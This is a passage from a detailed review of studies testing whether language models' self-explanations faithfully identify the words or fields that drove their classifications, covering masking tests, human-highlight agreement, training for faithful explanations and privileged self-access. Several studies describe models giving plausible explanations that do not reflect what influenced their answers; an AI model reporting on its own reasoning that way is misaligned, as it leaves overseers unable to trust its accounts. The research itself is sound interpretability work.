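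| Named by the model | Random, averaged over many orders | 0.23, 0.45, 0.68, 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Picked by attribution | Fixed ranking | 0.15, 0.45, 0.55, 1.00 | 0.54 |

The model's words score much better than the attribution method's words when the model's words are masked in greedy order. In random order, the two sets score almost the same, although masking all four of the attribution method's words lowers the probability more. A fair comparison would also apply the greedy search to the attribution method's top four words, or compare only the probabilities after all four words are masked.

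The gap between the greedy curve and Brandl and Eberle's random-order baseline shows how much the search contributed to the drop in probability. A greedy search would also find a masking order with a steeper-than-average drop for a set of random words, so a random-word control needs the same search as the named words.

Greedy ordering can order words badly even for the sets it favours. Like occlusion, it starts by deleting single words, so it may leave two redundant words until late even though masking them together would have had a large effect.

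### Film reviews in three languages and reports of forced labour

Brandl and Eberle first released their study in October 2024 as *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, and later revised and retitled it. "Zero-shot" means the prompts contain no worked examples. One task is sentiment classification of film reviews in English, Danish and Italian. Another uses RaFoLa, a collection of English news articles in which annotators marked signs of forced labour, such as withheld wages. The second task is harder to explain with a short list of words, because the articles are longer and the evidence may be a description of working conditions rather than a single word.

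For agreement with the annotators, they use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a text has 20 words, and the annotator and the model each mark 4, with 2 in common. They agree on 16 of the 20 words, counting the 14 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 80 per cent. If both had marked 4 words at random, they would agree on 68 per cent on average. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Random words score about zero, so kappa includes a random baseline for agreement, but not for the effect of masking.

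A model can beat that baseline slightly by avoiding stop words. Brandl and Eberle found that 43% of the words in their film reviews were stop words. If an annotator marked 10 of the other 57 words in a 100-word review, a model that picked 10 of those 57 at random would have an expected kappa of about 0.08. To score much higher, a model has to find the particular content words that people mark.

The comparison is with two kinds of attribution method. One is input-times-gradient, which Fayyaz's team also used. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the answer's score and passes it backwards through the network. Each layer divides the score among its inputs according to how much each contributed, until every input token has a share.

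In the 2024 version, Brandl and Eberle report that self-explanations agreed with human highlights more closely than LRP did and were about as faithful. In the revised version, they put more weight on the finding that agreement with people depended heavily on text length and task complexity. The attribution methods tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens, which people rarely mark.

LRP's low agreement with people therefore doesn't count against it as a description of the model. A network may use a line break or a full stop to organise its input, and an accurate method would then give that token a high score. Only the masking curves, however, give evidence on whether the token affects the choice between two labels.

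Brandl and Eberle publish those curves as charts, without a table of values. The similar faithfulness of self-explanations and LRP is hard to interpret if one method's words are masked in a greedy order and the other's in a fixed ranking, because the greedy search could make up for weaker words. They also evaluate faithfulness only on correct predictions. A model is more likely to have used the words people highlight when it is right, so this choice leaves out the texts where human judgment and the model's behaviour are most likely to diverge.

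### Food recalls and film-review snippets

Randl's team tested Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on two tasks, one objective and one subjective. The first was to sort 200 food recall notices, averaging 95 characters, into six types of hazard. Experts had marked the reason for each recall, usually one or two words such as the name of a bacterium. The second was to judge the sentiment of 200 film-review snippets of one to three sentences, which averaged 344 characters and contained up to six human highlights.

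After the model gave its label, the researchers asked in the same conversation for the most important phrase "influencing your assessment". This wording is better than asking which words determine the sentiment in general, because the model's own answer is already in the conversation. When a text had several human highlights, they asked for the same number of phrases.

The number of phrases matched, but their lengths could differ. One snippet first mentions hints that the film might be great fun, then adds, "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 classified it as negative and gave the entire second sentence as its phrase, 5 of the snippet's 18 words. An annotator might have marked only "Alas".

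The masking test masked a fifth of the tokens at each step, adding random tokens when the named words didn't fill that fifth. At roughly four characters per token, a recall notice has about 24 tokens, so the first step masked about five. If the model had named a two-token hazard, the other three were random. In the snippet about hints, the first step would have masked only part of the sentence Llama 3 named. An attribution method scores every token, so it could fill each step without random tokens.

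Converting phrases to token scores created another problem because the researchers marked only the first occurrence of each phrase. If a notice mentioned salmonella twice, the second mention counted as unimportant and could stay in the text after the first was removed. This would make a correct explanation look worse.

### Agreement with human highlights

Randl's team measured the similarity of two explanations by calculating Pearson's correlation between them for each text. For a 20-token notice in which the experts marked 2 tokens and the model named 2, the correlation is 1 if both match, 0.44 if one matches and -0.11 if neither does. Choosing tokens at random gives an average correlation of zero. The researchers plot the spread of correlations but give no averages, because they could not assume the values were normally distributed. They do not report a random baseline for the correlations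 or for the masking test.

On the recall notices, self-explanations correlated clearly and positively with the expert highlights. On the film snippets, some named phrases matched the human highlights exactly, while others shared no words with them. The three attribution methods did not correlate with the human highlights on the snippets. On both tasks, self-explanations matched the human highlights more closely on average than the attribution methods did.

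The models classified the film snippets much better than the recall notices. Their F1 scores, averaged equally over the labels, were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.95 on the snippets and 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34 on the notices. Equal averaging gives rare hazards a lot of weight, so the models may have classified a larger share of notices correctly than the low scores suggest. They must still have misclassified many, and the researchers do not mention excluding those.

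This makes the clear agreement on the recall notices less impressive. If a model sorts a salmonella recall under "chemical" and then names "salmonella" as its reason, it agrees perfectly with the experts, but "salmonella" is a poor explanation of why it answered "chemical". The model can find the hazard in a short notice, but that is a separate skill from reporting what led to its label.

### Agreement did not predict the masking results

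The recall notices also allow a direct comparison between agreement and faithfulness. Randl's team used three attribution methods. AGrad combines attention weights with gradients in the last layer. GradIn is their name for input-times-gradient. IGrad, which they devised, estimates how the input would have to change to produce a given change in the output.

| Explanation | Correlation with expert highlights | Among the best in the masking test? |
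|---|---|---|
| Self-explanations | Clearly positive | Yes |
| GradIn | Clearly positive | No |
| AGrad | Positive for Llama 3 only | No |
| IGrad | No clear correlation | Yes |
| Expert highlights | (the standard itself) | Yes |

GradIn picked much the same words as the experts but was not among the top methods on the masking test, while IGrad was among them despite picking different words. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* reports no clear connection between agreement with the experts and masking results. Five kinds of explanation on one task are too few to rule out a connection, but in the table, high agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient for a top masking result.

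On the film snippets, the human highlights and the model's own rewrites of a text to reverse the label it had given were among the most faithful explanations for the two larger models. The named phrases did about as well as the attribution methods. The researchers conclude that attribution methods are no more faithful than self-explanations, whereas Fayyaz's team found that gradients did better on sentence pairs. The two teams used different tasks, and they differed in whether they trained the models first and how finely they masked the text, so both results can be right.

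Named phrases and human highlights did especially well when the researchers masked the least important tokens first. Masking in this order is close to a sufficiency test because the important words disappear last. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result, since attribution methods often give punctuation a high score, and punctuation can be crucial for understanding a sentence without being important for the task. The result also calls for caution because almost any competent classifier would label a notice reduced to the word "salmonella" as "biological", whatever it had used in the full notice.

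### What a match with human judgment can tell a tester

Randl's team attribute the faithfulness of self-explanations to the model imitating human judgment by producing the explanation its training data makes most probable. If the words people would mark also drive the classification, the explanation passes an erasure test without the model using any information about its own workings. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 extension, calls such an explanation the model's "guess". It covers more models but isn't independent support for the theory, because it is by the same researchers.

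The masking results fit this account, but they would look much the same if a model could detect which words it had used and those words were usually the ones people mark. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester needs texts on which the model and the annotators pick different words. If masking the model's phrase in those texts changed more labels than masking an equal number of highlighted words, the model would have identified something about its own decision that the annotators missed. The film snippets with no overlap would have been suitable, but Randl's team do not report results for them separately.

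A match with human highlights still has some value. In a short notice with one decisive word, a correct answer probably depends on that word, and a model that names something else has probably given a bad explanation. This inference is weaker for longer texts, which contain more possible evidence, and it fails when the model has misclassified the text. It also relies on knowledge of the task, so anyone who had read the notice could have given an equally good explanation.

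Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that language models are good at producing plausible explanations. An outside procedure can also make explanations more plausible. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, made attention maps look more like human explanations by grouping the scores into a few levels. The increase in similarity came entirely from how the scores were presented, and the model's predictions did not change.

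Disagreement with people also doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. *Legal experts disagree* (2026) found that the passages extracted as a model's reasons for predicting a legal violation differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave, even though the passages scored very well on quantitative measures. The model may have relied on evidence that a lawyer would reject. If so, an accurate explanation should differ from the lawyers' reasons, and an explanation that cited the passages they preferred would conceal the problem.

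In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues use attribution instead of human highlights. They estimate which parts of the input drove a model's answer and which drove its explanation, then compare the two sets, which often differ. This comparison doesn't penalise a model for using unusual evidence, but it depends on the attribution scores being right. GradIn's results on the recall notices show that a method can pick sensible words and still do worse than other methods in an erasure test.

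## Training a model to name words that change its answer (2025)

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Tomoki Doi, Masaru Isonuma and Hitomi Yanaka trained two models to name words whose removal had already been shown to affect the answer. The earlier erasure tests had used whatever words a model named. After training, removing the named words changed the model's answer more often in five of six comparisons, and more than twice as often in two of them. Unlike the other studies, this one also measured how often removing the best possible single word changes the answer. It does not show that the models learned about themselves, because a model could do well just by learning which words tend to sway a classifier.

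### Finding the most influential word

The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, which is Llama 2 trained further to follow instructions. Their three tasks were judging whether a tweet is positive or negative (Sentiment140), deciding whether one sentence implies another (SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends), and sorting news headlines into four topics (AGNews). The texts are short, with tweets averaging 13 words and headlines fewer than 7.

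For each text, Doi's team scored every word by occlusion, using the probability of the label the model had chosen and replacing the word with [REDACTED] instead of deleting it:

influence of w = p(label | full text) − p(label | text with w redacted)

The model should name the word with the largest influence. The tweet "I hate waking up early" has five words, so it takes six classifications.

Each training example is a short conversation in which the model labels a text, the user asks for the single most important word, and the reply is the most influential word. The team trained the models only on that last reply, not on the classification. In a redaction version, the reply is the whole text with that word replaced by the marker. The team also trained the models to rewrite a text so that its label would change.

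They used about 50,000 examples for each task and mixed in 10,000 from Tulu's original instruction training to keep the models from losing their other skills. Needing this original data restricts the method to models whose training data is public. Finding the influential words for the 7B model took 21 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 8 for the training.

As a control, the team trained other copies on only the correct labels, to test whether practice at the task was enough to improve the words they named.

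The test followed Madsen's procedure on about 5,000 new texts per task, with two differences. The model explained its label in the same conversation, and the prompts did not offer "unknown" as an answer, so the score is a flip rate. The one-word limit keeps the explanations equal in length.

### How often any single word can change the answer

To check their training data, Doi's team compared the word the untrained model named in each of 1,000 tweets with the most influential word in that tweet. Redacting the word the 7B model named changed the label in 12.4 per cent of cases, while redacting the most influential word changed it in 34.2 per cent. For the 13B model, the figures were 13.4 and 30.4 per cent.

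About two thirds of the tweets therefore kept their label even without their most influential word. The untrained model's flip rate of 12.4 per cent was about 36 per cent of the highest rate that removing one word could achieve. On most of the tweets where it failed, hardly any choice of word could have changed the label.

If the two labels' probabilities always added up to 1, 34.2 per cent would be a strict upper limit for one-word explanations. The label would change when its probability fell below one half. Erasing the most influential word lowers that probability the most, so if this did not change the label, erasing any other single word would not either.

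A language model also gives some probability to other replies, so exceptions are possible. Suppose redacting one word lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.45 and raises "negative" to 0.40, with the remaining 0.15 going to replies such as "neutral", so the label stays positive. Redacting another word might lower "positive" only to 0.47 but raise "negative" to 0.50, which changes the label even though this word has less influence. Exceptions should be more common with three or four labels, because the lost probability can be spread over several alternatives. The team published the comparison only for tweets, so the ceilings on sentence pairs and headlines are unknown.

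The study has no random-word control, but the ceiling helps in judging whether the untrained model's words beat random ones. If each tweet that one word could flip had exactly one such word among its 13, a random choice would flip about 2.6 per cent of all tweets. For a random choice to reach 12.4 per cent, those tweets would need an average of nearly five such words each. A borderline tweet might have that many, since any marker might change the answer, but it seems too high for an average. The untrained model's words therefore probably did beat random ones on these tweets. In a headline of six or seven words, a random choice would hit the decisive word much more often.

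### Flip rates after training

The table gives the percentage of labels that changed when the model's chosen word was missing. "Labels" refers to the control copies, and "words" to the copies trained on influential words.

| Task | Model | Naming: untrained | Naming: labels | Naming: words | Redacting: untrained | Redacting: labels | Redacting: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 7B | 12.0 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 27.1 |
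| | 13B | 14.0 | 14.1 | 25.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Sentence pairs | 7B | 19.9 | 16.1 | 45.7 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| | 13B | 17.7 | 18.2 | 29.9 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 30.6 |
| Headlines | 7B | 24.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 | 23.7 | 13.6 | 32.3 |
| | 13B | 18.5 | 9.9 | 28.1 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 26.5 |

On tweets, the trained 7B model's rate of 30.0 per cent is close to the limit of 34.2 per cent for the most influential words. However, the two figures come from different tweets, and the limit was measured on the model before training, so the trained model may be slightly further from its own limit than this suggests.

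By contrast, training on correct labels left the naming results for tweets almost unchanged and roughly halved those for headlines. The control copies were about 90 per cent accurate, so this looks like the pattern in Fayyaz's biographies, where better classifiers' answers were harder to flip.

Training on influential words did not help in two cases. The 7B model's naming score on headlines fell from 24.8 to 19.9 per cent, and the 13B model's redaction score on sentence pairs fell by about a point. Sampling error cannot explain the first drop, because each figure is based on at least about 4,500 headlines. But the team trained each version only once, so a second run might have given different results.

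### The classifier changed as well

Doi's team report no significant loss of accuracy from training on explanations. Their own figures show large losses on some tasks.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | After training to name | After training to redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 7B | 73.7% | 80.4% | 78.0% |
| | 13B | 71.2% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 7B | 76.0% | 68.5% | 70.6% |
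| | 13B | 81.4% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Headlines | 7B | 75.0% | 53.2% | 74.3% |
| | 13B | 81.5% | 59.7% | 80.7% |

The flip rates before and after training come from what are in effect different classifiers. A damaged classifier may give less confident answers, and then removing almost any word could change them. The 7B model's naming score on sentence pairs more than doubled while its accuracy fell by 7.5 points, and some of that gain could come from instability. The control copies cannot rule this out, because their accuracy rose.

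Damage in the form of label collapse could also explain the 7B model's drop in flip rate on headlines. The copy trained to redact kept its accuracy on the same headlines, and its flip rate rose. But the 13B model lost as much accuracy as the 7B model when trained to name words, and its flip rate also rose, so lower accuracy does not consistently raise or lower the flip rate.

Two further measurements on the trained models would settle much of this. Redacting random words would show how easily the new classifier changes its answer, and recomputing the most influential words would give the new upper limit on how often redaction can change it.

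### Explanations that broke the format

The flip rates exclude explanations that broke the rules, for example by naming a word not in the text or altering other words during a redaction. Doi's team treat these as failures to follow instructions, not as evidence of unfaithfulness. The exclusions make little difference for named words, because at least 84 per cent of the untrained models' replies were valid.

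The untrained 7B model produced a valid redaction for only 886 of 5,000 tweets, compared with 4,706 after training. In the rise from 10.2 to 27.1 per cent, the first figure therefore covers only the small group of tweets that the untrained model managed to redact, while the second covers nearly all of them. The untrained model may have managed to copy mainly the shortest tweets, where one word matters more.

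If broken redactions count as failures, as they would for someone who needs a usable one, the 7B model's success rate on tweets rose from 1.8 to 25.5 per cent. Better formatting alone would have raised it to about 9.6 per cent if the model had chosen words no better than before, and better word choices would account for the rest.

### More words, other tasks and other forms

The team had trained the models with single words, but on tweets it also let them choose any number of words. The flip rate for named words rose from 21.6 to 45.1 per cent for the 7B model and from 23.4 to 43.5 per cent for the 13B model. For redactions, it rose from 7.4 to 15.4 per cent and from 12.5 to 17.4 per cent respectively.

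Those totals do not correct for length, so the team also grouped the explanations by number of words, from one to five. The trained models did better at every length when they listed words, but not consistently when they redacted them. The grouping removes the direct benefit of longer lists, but the trained and untrained models may still have given explanations of the same length for different kinds of tweet.

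The gains in naming also carried over to tasks the model had not been trained on. After training on tweets, the 13B model's flip rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on headlines, compared with 12.2 and 9.6 points after training directly on those tasks. Redaction and rewriting transferred poorly between tasks.

Doi's team also report consistent transfer between the three forms of explanation. Some transfer between naming and redacting is almost inevitable, since naming "hate" and redacting "hate" produce the same text for the second classification. Some of the evidence also rests on very few valid answers. After the 13B model had learned to name words, only 175 of its redacted tweets were valid, and only one of its redacted headlines was. Models trained to redact adapted better to naming, with more than 3,000 valid answers on every task.

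### Self-knowledge or a general skill

A model that had learned that "not", "hate" and "love" sway sentiment classifiers would pass many of these tests without having any information about itself. It might also have learned habits peculiar to Tulu 2, such as a heavy reliance on negation, from the 50,000 examples, but an outside observer could learn them from the same examples. Researchers reserve the term privileged access for information inside a model that the model can use and an outside observer cannot.

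After the model was trained on tweets, the words that most often passed the test included "not", "no", "miss" and "hate" for tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines. Doi's team suggest that the model is not applying one fixed rule everywhere. That seems right, but a person who had never seen the model would also look for feelings in a tweet and for countries or companies in a headline.

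Testing the trained model on another model's answers would measure its general skill at finding words that change a classifier's label. If the words Tulu named flipped an unrelated classifier's labels as often as its own, after adjusting for the highest flip rate possible for each classifier, the training would have taught Tulu about texts rather than about itself. A higher rate on its own labels would mean Tulu had learned something specific to itself, though it may have learned this only from the training examples.

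To test for privileged access, a researcher would have to train an unrelated model on the same examples of Tulu's influential words, then have both models name words for new texts that Tulu had classified. Since both would have seen the same evidence, better performance by Tulu would suggest that it has information about itself that the other model lacks. Nobody appears to have run this test on named words, but two studies have run it on a similar task, and their results conflict.

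Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 predictions about Qwen, and trained separate copies of both on predictions about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. All four trained versions matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation.

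Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the same pair of model families and found that Qwen had a large advantage over Llama in predicting Qwen's answers. They added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. After training, Qwen got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time and Llama 58.1 per cent. Without training, Qwen got both right 8.9 per cent of the time.

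Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a broad task may need more training before privileged access appears. The hint task may also allow an easier method. Qwen can predict its answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again, whereas Llama has to learn what Qwen tends to answer. This gives Qwen a real advantage, but it doesn't require any record of what influenced the original answer. A model could use the same method in an erasure test by classifying the text without a word before deciding whether to name that word.

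The two Tulu models would be a poor pair for this experiment because they are too alike. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. A less similar model would make any inside information easier to detect.

### Rewarding explanations in other ways

In June 2025, Admoni and colleagues had already used their comparison of attributions to train models. They had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations for each answer. They then trained the models to prefer the explanation whose LIME or gradient scores best matched the answer's over the one whose scores matched worst.

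The gains were small. On common-sense questions with LIME, the average rank correlation for the 8B model rose from 0.18 to 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the best explanations alone, which is closer to Doi's method, lowered it to 0.11. Improvements under LIME mostly did not appear under the gradient method, or vice versa. The researchers never removed the words an explanation cited, so these correlations do not show whether the explanations would have done better in an erasure test.

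In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and is rewarded for good ones. They inserted a word such as "tutorially" into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model's explanation if it mentioned a word that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. Half of the inserted words changed the answer, so the model could not do well by always mentioning the inserted word or never mentioning it.

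They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention. For random words, training raised it from 0.05 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.21 to 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. On datasets not used in training, the correlation reached only 0.07 and 0.09, respectively. Training worked better for inserted sentences such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", for which Qwen reached 0.69 on new datasets. These sentences come from a short list of templates, which probably makes them easier to recognise than arbitrary adverbs.

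Cheah and colleagues also report that Llama's training on random words carried over to these opinions, with a correlation of 0.178. In their results table, however, 0.178 is the correlation for training on the opinions and testing on random words. The correlation for training on random words and testing on the opinions is only 0.057, barely above the untrained model's 0.038.

They trained separate copies to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed the answer. These copies became much better at detecting influence but still rarely mentioned the word when explaining an answer in ordinary prose. Doi's approach may have a similar limit, since a model that has learned to give the right single word on request might also leave it out of a normal explanation.

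All three schemes take their training signal from the model before training, but training then changes the model. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels. Admoni and colleagues checked whether a trained model could explain the untrained model's answers. Most of the gain remained for the 8B model but almost vanished for a 3B model.

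Karvonen and colleagues penalised changes in the model's ordinary replies during training to keep its behaviour the same. Its behaviour barely changed, and its predictions about itself did not improve. A similar penalty might have prevented the loss of accuracy in Doi's experiment, and the flip rates before and after training would then have been measured on nearly the same classifier.

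## GPT-5 and Claude explain which database fields decided a match (2026)

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested much newer models than Doi's team had. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B decide whether two database records describe the same thing and score how much each field or word contributed. Removing the features that the models scored highest reduced performance less than removing those picked by two outside methods. But the models' scores helped narrow the search, since the outside methods did almost as well with much less computation when they examined only features that the models had rated highly. The study has no random-word control, and apparent copying errors in its published figures make some comparisons uncertain.

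### Two Nikon cameras

Entity resolution means finding records in different databases that refer to the same product, person or place. In the paper's example, one record reads "Model: Nikon D850, Sensor: Full-frame CMOS" and the other reads "Model: Nikon D750, Sensor: CMOS". The model classifies them as not matching.

An explanation by word might score "D850" at 0.8, "D750" at 0.6 and "Full-frame" at 0.1. An explanation by field scores each entry as a whole, and might give 0.7 to the second camera's model field, 0.6 to the first camera's and 0.2 or less to the sensor fields. The other half of the study covers counterfactual explanations, such as changing "D850" to "D750" to turn the pair into a match.

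The paper lists the models as ChatGPT-5.0 (December 2025), Claude-4.6-Sonnet (April 2026) and LLaMA 3.1-8B (December 2025). The months are presumably when the researchers ran the models, and the names do not identify exact snapshots. The researchers set the temperature to 0, repeated every experiment five times and averaged the results.

Seven of the ten datasets are public benchmarks: Abt-Buy, Amazon-Google, Walmart-Amazon, BeerAdvo-RateBeer, Fodors-Zagats, Cameras and Watches. These may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers used another model, Mistral Nemo, to generate records of fictional books and car parts. They also built FakER, a stress test in which each record has 105 text fields of names, addresses and sentences, with typos and abbreviations added. The test sets range from 91 to 2,293 pairs.

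With each of the three prompts, the model must give its answer and the explanations in a single reply. The zero-shot prompt only describes what the explanations should contain. The chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction to reason step by step. The in-context prompt adds ten solved pairs with explanations. Madsen's team had avoided such examples, and Teofili's team does not say how it chose the explanations in its prompt. None of the prompts includes a method for calculating the scores, because the researchers wanted to test the explanations a model gives by itself, not its ability to follow a procedure.

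### The area under an F1 curve

The faithfulness measure gives one score for a whole dataset. The researchers remove the 10 per cent of features with the highest scores from every pair of records, ask the model again and calculate its F1 score over all the pairs. They repeat this for 20, 33, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve of these F1 scores. Lower is better, because removing features in a good order should make performance collapse early. If F1 were 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0 and 0 at the six removal sizes, the area under straight lines joining the points would be about 0.12.

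In entity resolution, F1 usually measures how well the model finds the matches:

F1 = 2 × correct matches / (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed matches)

F1 compares the model's new answer with the correct one, whereas comprehensiveness and flip rate compare it with the model's original answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score input features, warns that researchers measure faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways", and the choice matters here when the model's original answer is wrong. Suppose a dataset has 20 true matches, and the model finds 18 of them but also reports 6 false matches. Its F1 is 36/44, or 0.82. If removing the top features corrects all 6 false matches and changes nothing else, F1 rises to 36/38, or 0.95. The explanations correctly identified what caused the six errors, but the rise in F1 counts against them. Teofili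 and colleagues stress that an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful.

F1 does not count correct rejections. If a dataset has 20 matches and 80 non-matches, and removing features makes the model reject all 20 matches, F1 falls to zero even if none of the other 80 answers changes. The area can therefore be close to perfect even when removing the features named in the explanations leaves the answers for most pairs unchanged.

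Non-matches are also hard to flip by erasure. Removing a few words from two records with nothing in common will not make them look like the same product. Barlaug (2021), in *LEMON*, points out that most pairs of records do not match, and that when a system is confident that two records differ, removing features is unlikely to change its score much. The Nikon pair may be an exception, because its two records look much alike without "D850" and "D750".

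### LEMON and CERTA

Barlaug's LEMON adapts LIME to pairs of records. It explains one record at a time and leaves the other intact, because a word's effect often depends on whether it also appears in the other record. To explain a non-match, it also estimates how a feature could have made the two records match, which cannot be learned by only removing features. Barlaug tested whether people could use the explanations to find a change that would reverse the system's answer. For non-matches, they succeeded 49 per cent of the time with LEMON and 15 per cent with a standard version of LIME. For matches, the figures were 64 and 54 per cent.

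*CERTEM* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated CERTA as a tool for debugging entity resolution. CERTA replaces field values with real ones from other records instead of deleting them. To explain why the D850 record does not match the D750 record, it looks for a third record that the model does match with the D750. It then copies values from that record into the D850 record until the answer flips. After repeating this with many third records, it scores each field by the share of flips in which that field had changed.

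Both methods query the model about many altered records, so they have the same advantage in an erasure test as occlusion and LIME. Some of the same researchers also developed CERTA.

### Results by model and level

The table gives the average area over the ten datasets.

| Level | Features ranked by | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | The model, zero-shot | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
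| | The model, chain-of-thought | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| | The model, in-context | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| | LEMON | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| | CERTA | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Words | The model, zero-shot | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| | The model, chain-of-thought | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| | The model, in-context | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| | LEMON | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | CERTA | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

CERTA has the best average everywhere, followed by LEMON. Teofili and colleagues describe GPT-5's scores as consistently the most trustworthy of the three models', but Claude's averages are slightly better in three of the six comparisons. They also report that chain-of-thought prompting significantly improved the field scores of GPT-5 and Llama, but both models' averages are slightly worse with it than with the zero-shot prompt. Llama's 0.32 depends heavily on an area of 0.90 on the Fodors-Zagats data,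 where the other two prompts gave 0.10 and 0.04. If 0.90 is a misprint for 0.09, the average falls to 0.24.

The researchers ran paired t-tests across the datasets and corrected for multiple comparisons. They report that the outside methods beat self-explanations in every comparison, by 0.048 to 0.247 on average, and that every difference was statistically significant. The published figures do not fully support this. With the in-context prompt, GPT-5's field scores were within 0.05 of LEMON's on eight of the ten datasets, and about half of the average gap came from FakER. A paired t-test on those scores gives a p-value of about 0.07 even without the correction.

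The figures for the outside methods also appear to contain copying errors. Llama's word-level values are identical to its field-level values on every dataset, and GPT-5's word-level values are identical to Claude's field-level values. The counterfactual results contain similar duplicates. For the outside methods, only GPT-5's field-level values and Claude's word-level values are unaffected. In both of those sets, CERTA and LEMON still have clearly better averages than the models' own scores, which is consistent with gradients outperforming named words on Fayyaz's sentence pairs.

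### No random ranking

The study shows that CERTA and LEMON ranked features better than the models did, but it doesn't show whether the models ranked them better than chance. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses a similar curve of falling performance for models that combine several kinds of input, and compares it with a baseline that masks random features to check that the loss doesn't come from masking "just any features".

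The baseline could vary widely here, depending on how the model treats missing fields. The Abt-Buy records have three fields each, so a pair has six. Suppose the model stops reporting a match whenever either product name is missing and ignores the other four fields. Removing one random field would then eliminate a third of the matches, and removing three would eliminate 80 per cent. Starting from a perfect F1, a random order would give an area of roughly 0.25 to 0.30, depending on how the researchers rounded the number of fields. GPT-5's own field scores gave 0.06 to 0.08 on this dataset, so they would have easily beaten chance. But if the model rejects every pair with any blank field, every order would give an area of zero, and GPT-5's low figures would not be evidence about its explanations.

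In some cases, the models' scores were of little use. Llama's word scores on FakER gave areas of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with an F1 of 0.83 on the complete records. The curve covers at most the range from 0 to 100 per cent removed, so F1 must have averaged at least 0.78, which means that removing words in the order of Llama's scores barely affected its performance. A random order might also have done little damage, because FakER's records have so many fields that the remaining ones can usually still identify a match. But removing words in CERTA's order reduced the area to 0.18, so some words mattered much more than others.

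### Agreement between rankings

Teofili's team also checked whether the models ranked features consistently, using Kendall's tau. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Changing the prompt changed the ranking of the fields considerably. GPT-5 was the most consistent, with average correlations of 0.61 to 0.66 between prompts. Llama's ranged from 0.29 to 0.66, and Claude's from 0.31 to 0.37. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a model that reasons step by step may decide differently from one that answers immediately. But the researchers use the same measure in every case when they remove features, and at most one of two very different rankings can be the best order for a given decision process.

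To compare fields with words, the researchers averaged the scores of the words in each field and ranked the fields by those averages. The paper reports average correlations of 0.02 to 0.09 between this ranking and the one from the field scores. Averaging its separate figures for the datasets gives 0.07 to 0.15, perhaps because some of them are missing minus signs, but agreement is very weak either way.

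Averaging word scores across a field may exaggerate the disagreement. If a product title has eight words and only the model number matters, a score of 0.8 for that word and 0 for the rest averages to 0.1. A one-word price field with a score of 0.3 would then outrank the title, even though the same language model could reasonably give the title the highest field score. CERTA's field and word rankings also agreed only modestly. In the preprint, Teofili and colleagues report average correlations of 0.15 for GPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude.

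### What the models said about their scores

The preprint has an experiment that the published version leaves out. After a model had explained its answer, Teofili and colleagues asked it to describe exactly how it had calculated the scores. They collected 20 replies from each model, half about the fictional books and half about the car parts.

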